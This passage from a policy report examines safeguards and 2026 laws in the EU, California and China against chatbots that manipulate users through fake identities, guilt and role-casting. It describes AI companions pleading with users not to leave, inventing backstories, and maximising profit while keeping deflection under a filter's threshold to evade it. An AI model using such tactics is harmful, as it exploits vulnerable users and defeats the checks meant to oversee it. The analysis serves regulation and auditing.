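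The method's equations are public, so outsiders can check why the system rejected a reply, and developers can use ratings from the user's own culture. Campos-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing data comes from college students and that someone has to decide whose norms should count. They cite research in which replies based on the theory suited the situation better than ChatGPT's did. This shows that the method can make replies more appropriate, but not that it prevents manipulation.

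They do not discuss how a manipulator could use the same equations. If $D(m)$ is the deflection of a message $m$, $\delta$ the limit and $R(m)$ the company's expected profit, the safeguard allows any message with $D(m)\le\delta$. The manipulator then only has to solve

$$\max_m R(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(m)\le\delta$$

A filter that limits deflection, or how far a message departs from what people expect, would block clumsy manipulation but miss manipulation that seems normal. Asghar and Hoey's planner already works within a similar constraint when it searches for profitable messages near the expected one. In their game, a friend could defect against a scrooge with a deflection of only 6.0. People find deflections of up to about 8 expected, so a filter set at 8 would allow that defection.

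A filter that blocks high-deflection messages could even block true statements. By Campos-Castillo and colleagues' reasoning, "I am an AI" has high deflection when a chatbot playing a girlfriend says it. A plea from a fragile friend to a strong one would pass because it fits both roles. Any such filter should therefore exempt notices that the chatbot is an AI.

The identities entered into the calculation matter just as much. If the company enters "fellow sufferer" and "strong friend", the filter will favor messages that fit the deception. An auditor should enter "commercial software" and "customer" instead, but this is only a partial fix, because a warm message from software that people rate as pleasant may still produce little deflection.

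The theory seems more useful for tracking where a conversation leads. An auditor could estimate, message by message, which role the chatbot's replies assign to the user. If that role moves towards "caretaker" mainly when the user mentions cancelling, the pattern is suspicious even though each message looks normal. The alarm in the Aleph-IPOMDP similarly checks whole sequences of behaviour. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on a real chatbot. The results should go to someone independent of the sales team, because a company could use the same estimates to steer the user's role.

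### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act addresses manipulation mainly in Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

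The ban can apply to all three strategies because it depends on the technique and its consequences, not on whether anyone posed as human. The harm condition excludes many everyday cases. The price of a family plan is probably not significant harm, although months of exhaustion might be. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Being deep in debt may count as such a vulnerability, but simply hating to let others down does not.

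Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026. The amendment left the existing bans in force.

Article 50's AI disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. The duty does not apply where this is obvious, or to some law enforcement systems. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. For systems already on the market, the amending regulation postponed a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated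 content. It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

This duty covers a faked human identity and any manipulation that depends on it. It does not prohibit a chatbot that is disclosed as AI from inventing a sick father or assigning the user a role. It also only partly fits the debt forum case, because it binds the provider of a system. A lender that runs its bot on another company's system may count only as a "deployer", and deployers must label text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest. A website that only hosts the posts is not a deployer.

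California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue. Like the EU's duty to disclose, the law mainly addresses chatbots passing as human. It contains no general ban on guilt-tripping or on casting an adult as a caretaker.

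China prohibits emotional manipulation most explicitly. Its Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures ban using "emotional manipulation" to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' rights and interests. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses the same term, while City-Yuwa's translation has "psychological manipulation". Providers also may not flatter users into emotional dependence, or make psychological control or addiction an aim of the service.

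Some of the Chinese duties are specific enough to check:

- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and repeat it prominently when someone shows signs of dependence.
- They must remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold on to the user by continuing the conversation.
- They must encourage users in extreme distress to seek help, and alert a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger.
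- They may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives.

The rule on leaving would apply directly to a companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!", if a goodbye counts as a request to exit. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors goes further because it removes the relationship in which a child could take on the role of partner or caretaker. Together, the measures cover all three strategies, including altercasting, although they do not use that term.

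The Chinese measures have a narrower scope than the AI Act. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education where these involve no continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins think they probably do not extend to providers outside China. The highest fine under the measures themselves is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, though authorities can also suspend a service. App stores must act against apps that break the rules, for example by issuing a warning or removing them. Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover topics such as training data, complaints and responses to crises, but it requires no specific test for emotional pressure, so a provider could complete it without comparing its replies to dutiful users with its replies to independent ones.

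More Chinese rules may follow. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April the internet regulator had also released draft rules on digital virtual humans for consultation.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with the laws of California and New York. According to the paper, the American laws let adults decide what kind of artificial relationship they want and intervene mainly to prevent self-harm, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and try to shape the service itself. The American approach leaves room for someone who knowingly enjoys a needy companion, but it offers little protection to someone whose idea of what they want has changed over months of talking to one.

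### Matching safeguards to strategies

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence and reasoning above. "Manipulation" has the model's narrower sense.

| Safeguard | Faked identity | Manipulation | Altercasting | Closest legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the sender is an AI | Stops the claim to be human, not an invented past | Helps if the target thought the sender was human | Little effect | EU Article 50, California, China |
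| Proof of identity | Strong if it covers the claim people rely on | Strong in the same cases | Little effect | None of these laws requires it of a sender |
| Limits on using personal traits | Makes a tailored persona harder to choose | Some effect | Makes a fitting role harder to choose | China's data rules, EU data protection law |
| Warnings during the conversation | Some effect if they reveal the hidden aim | Reduced belief shift in one experiment | Untested, and the label should name the role | None of these laws requires it |
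| Testing with paired users and pushback | Finds personas that appear only when profitable | Finds targeted pressure | Finds it if testers also measure the user's role | China requires safety assessments, without this test |
| Exit or cancellation outside the chat | No effect | Removes pressure at the last moment | Removes the last plea, not the role | China's rule on leaving |
| Limit on deflection | Catches clumsy fakes only | Weak, and a manipulator can use it | Weak, and it may favour replies that fit the role | None |
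| Help in finding other support | No effect | Indirect | Promising but untested | California and China, only for users in crisis |
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Covered if it leads to harm | Covered if it leads to harm | Covered if it leads to harm | EU Article 5, China |
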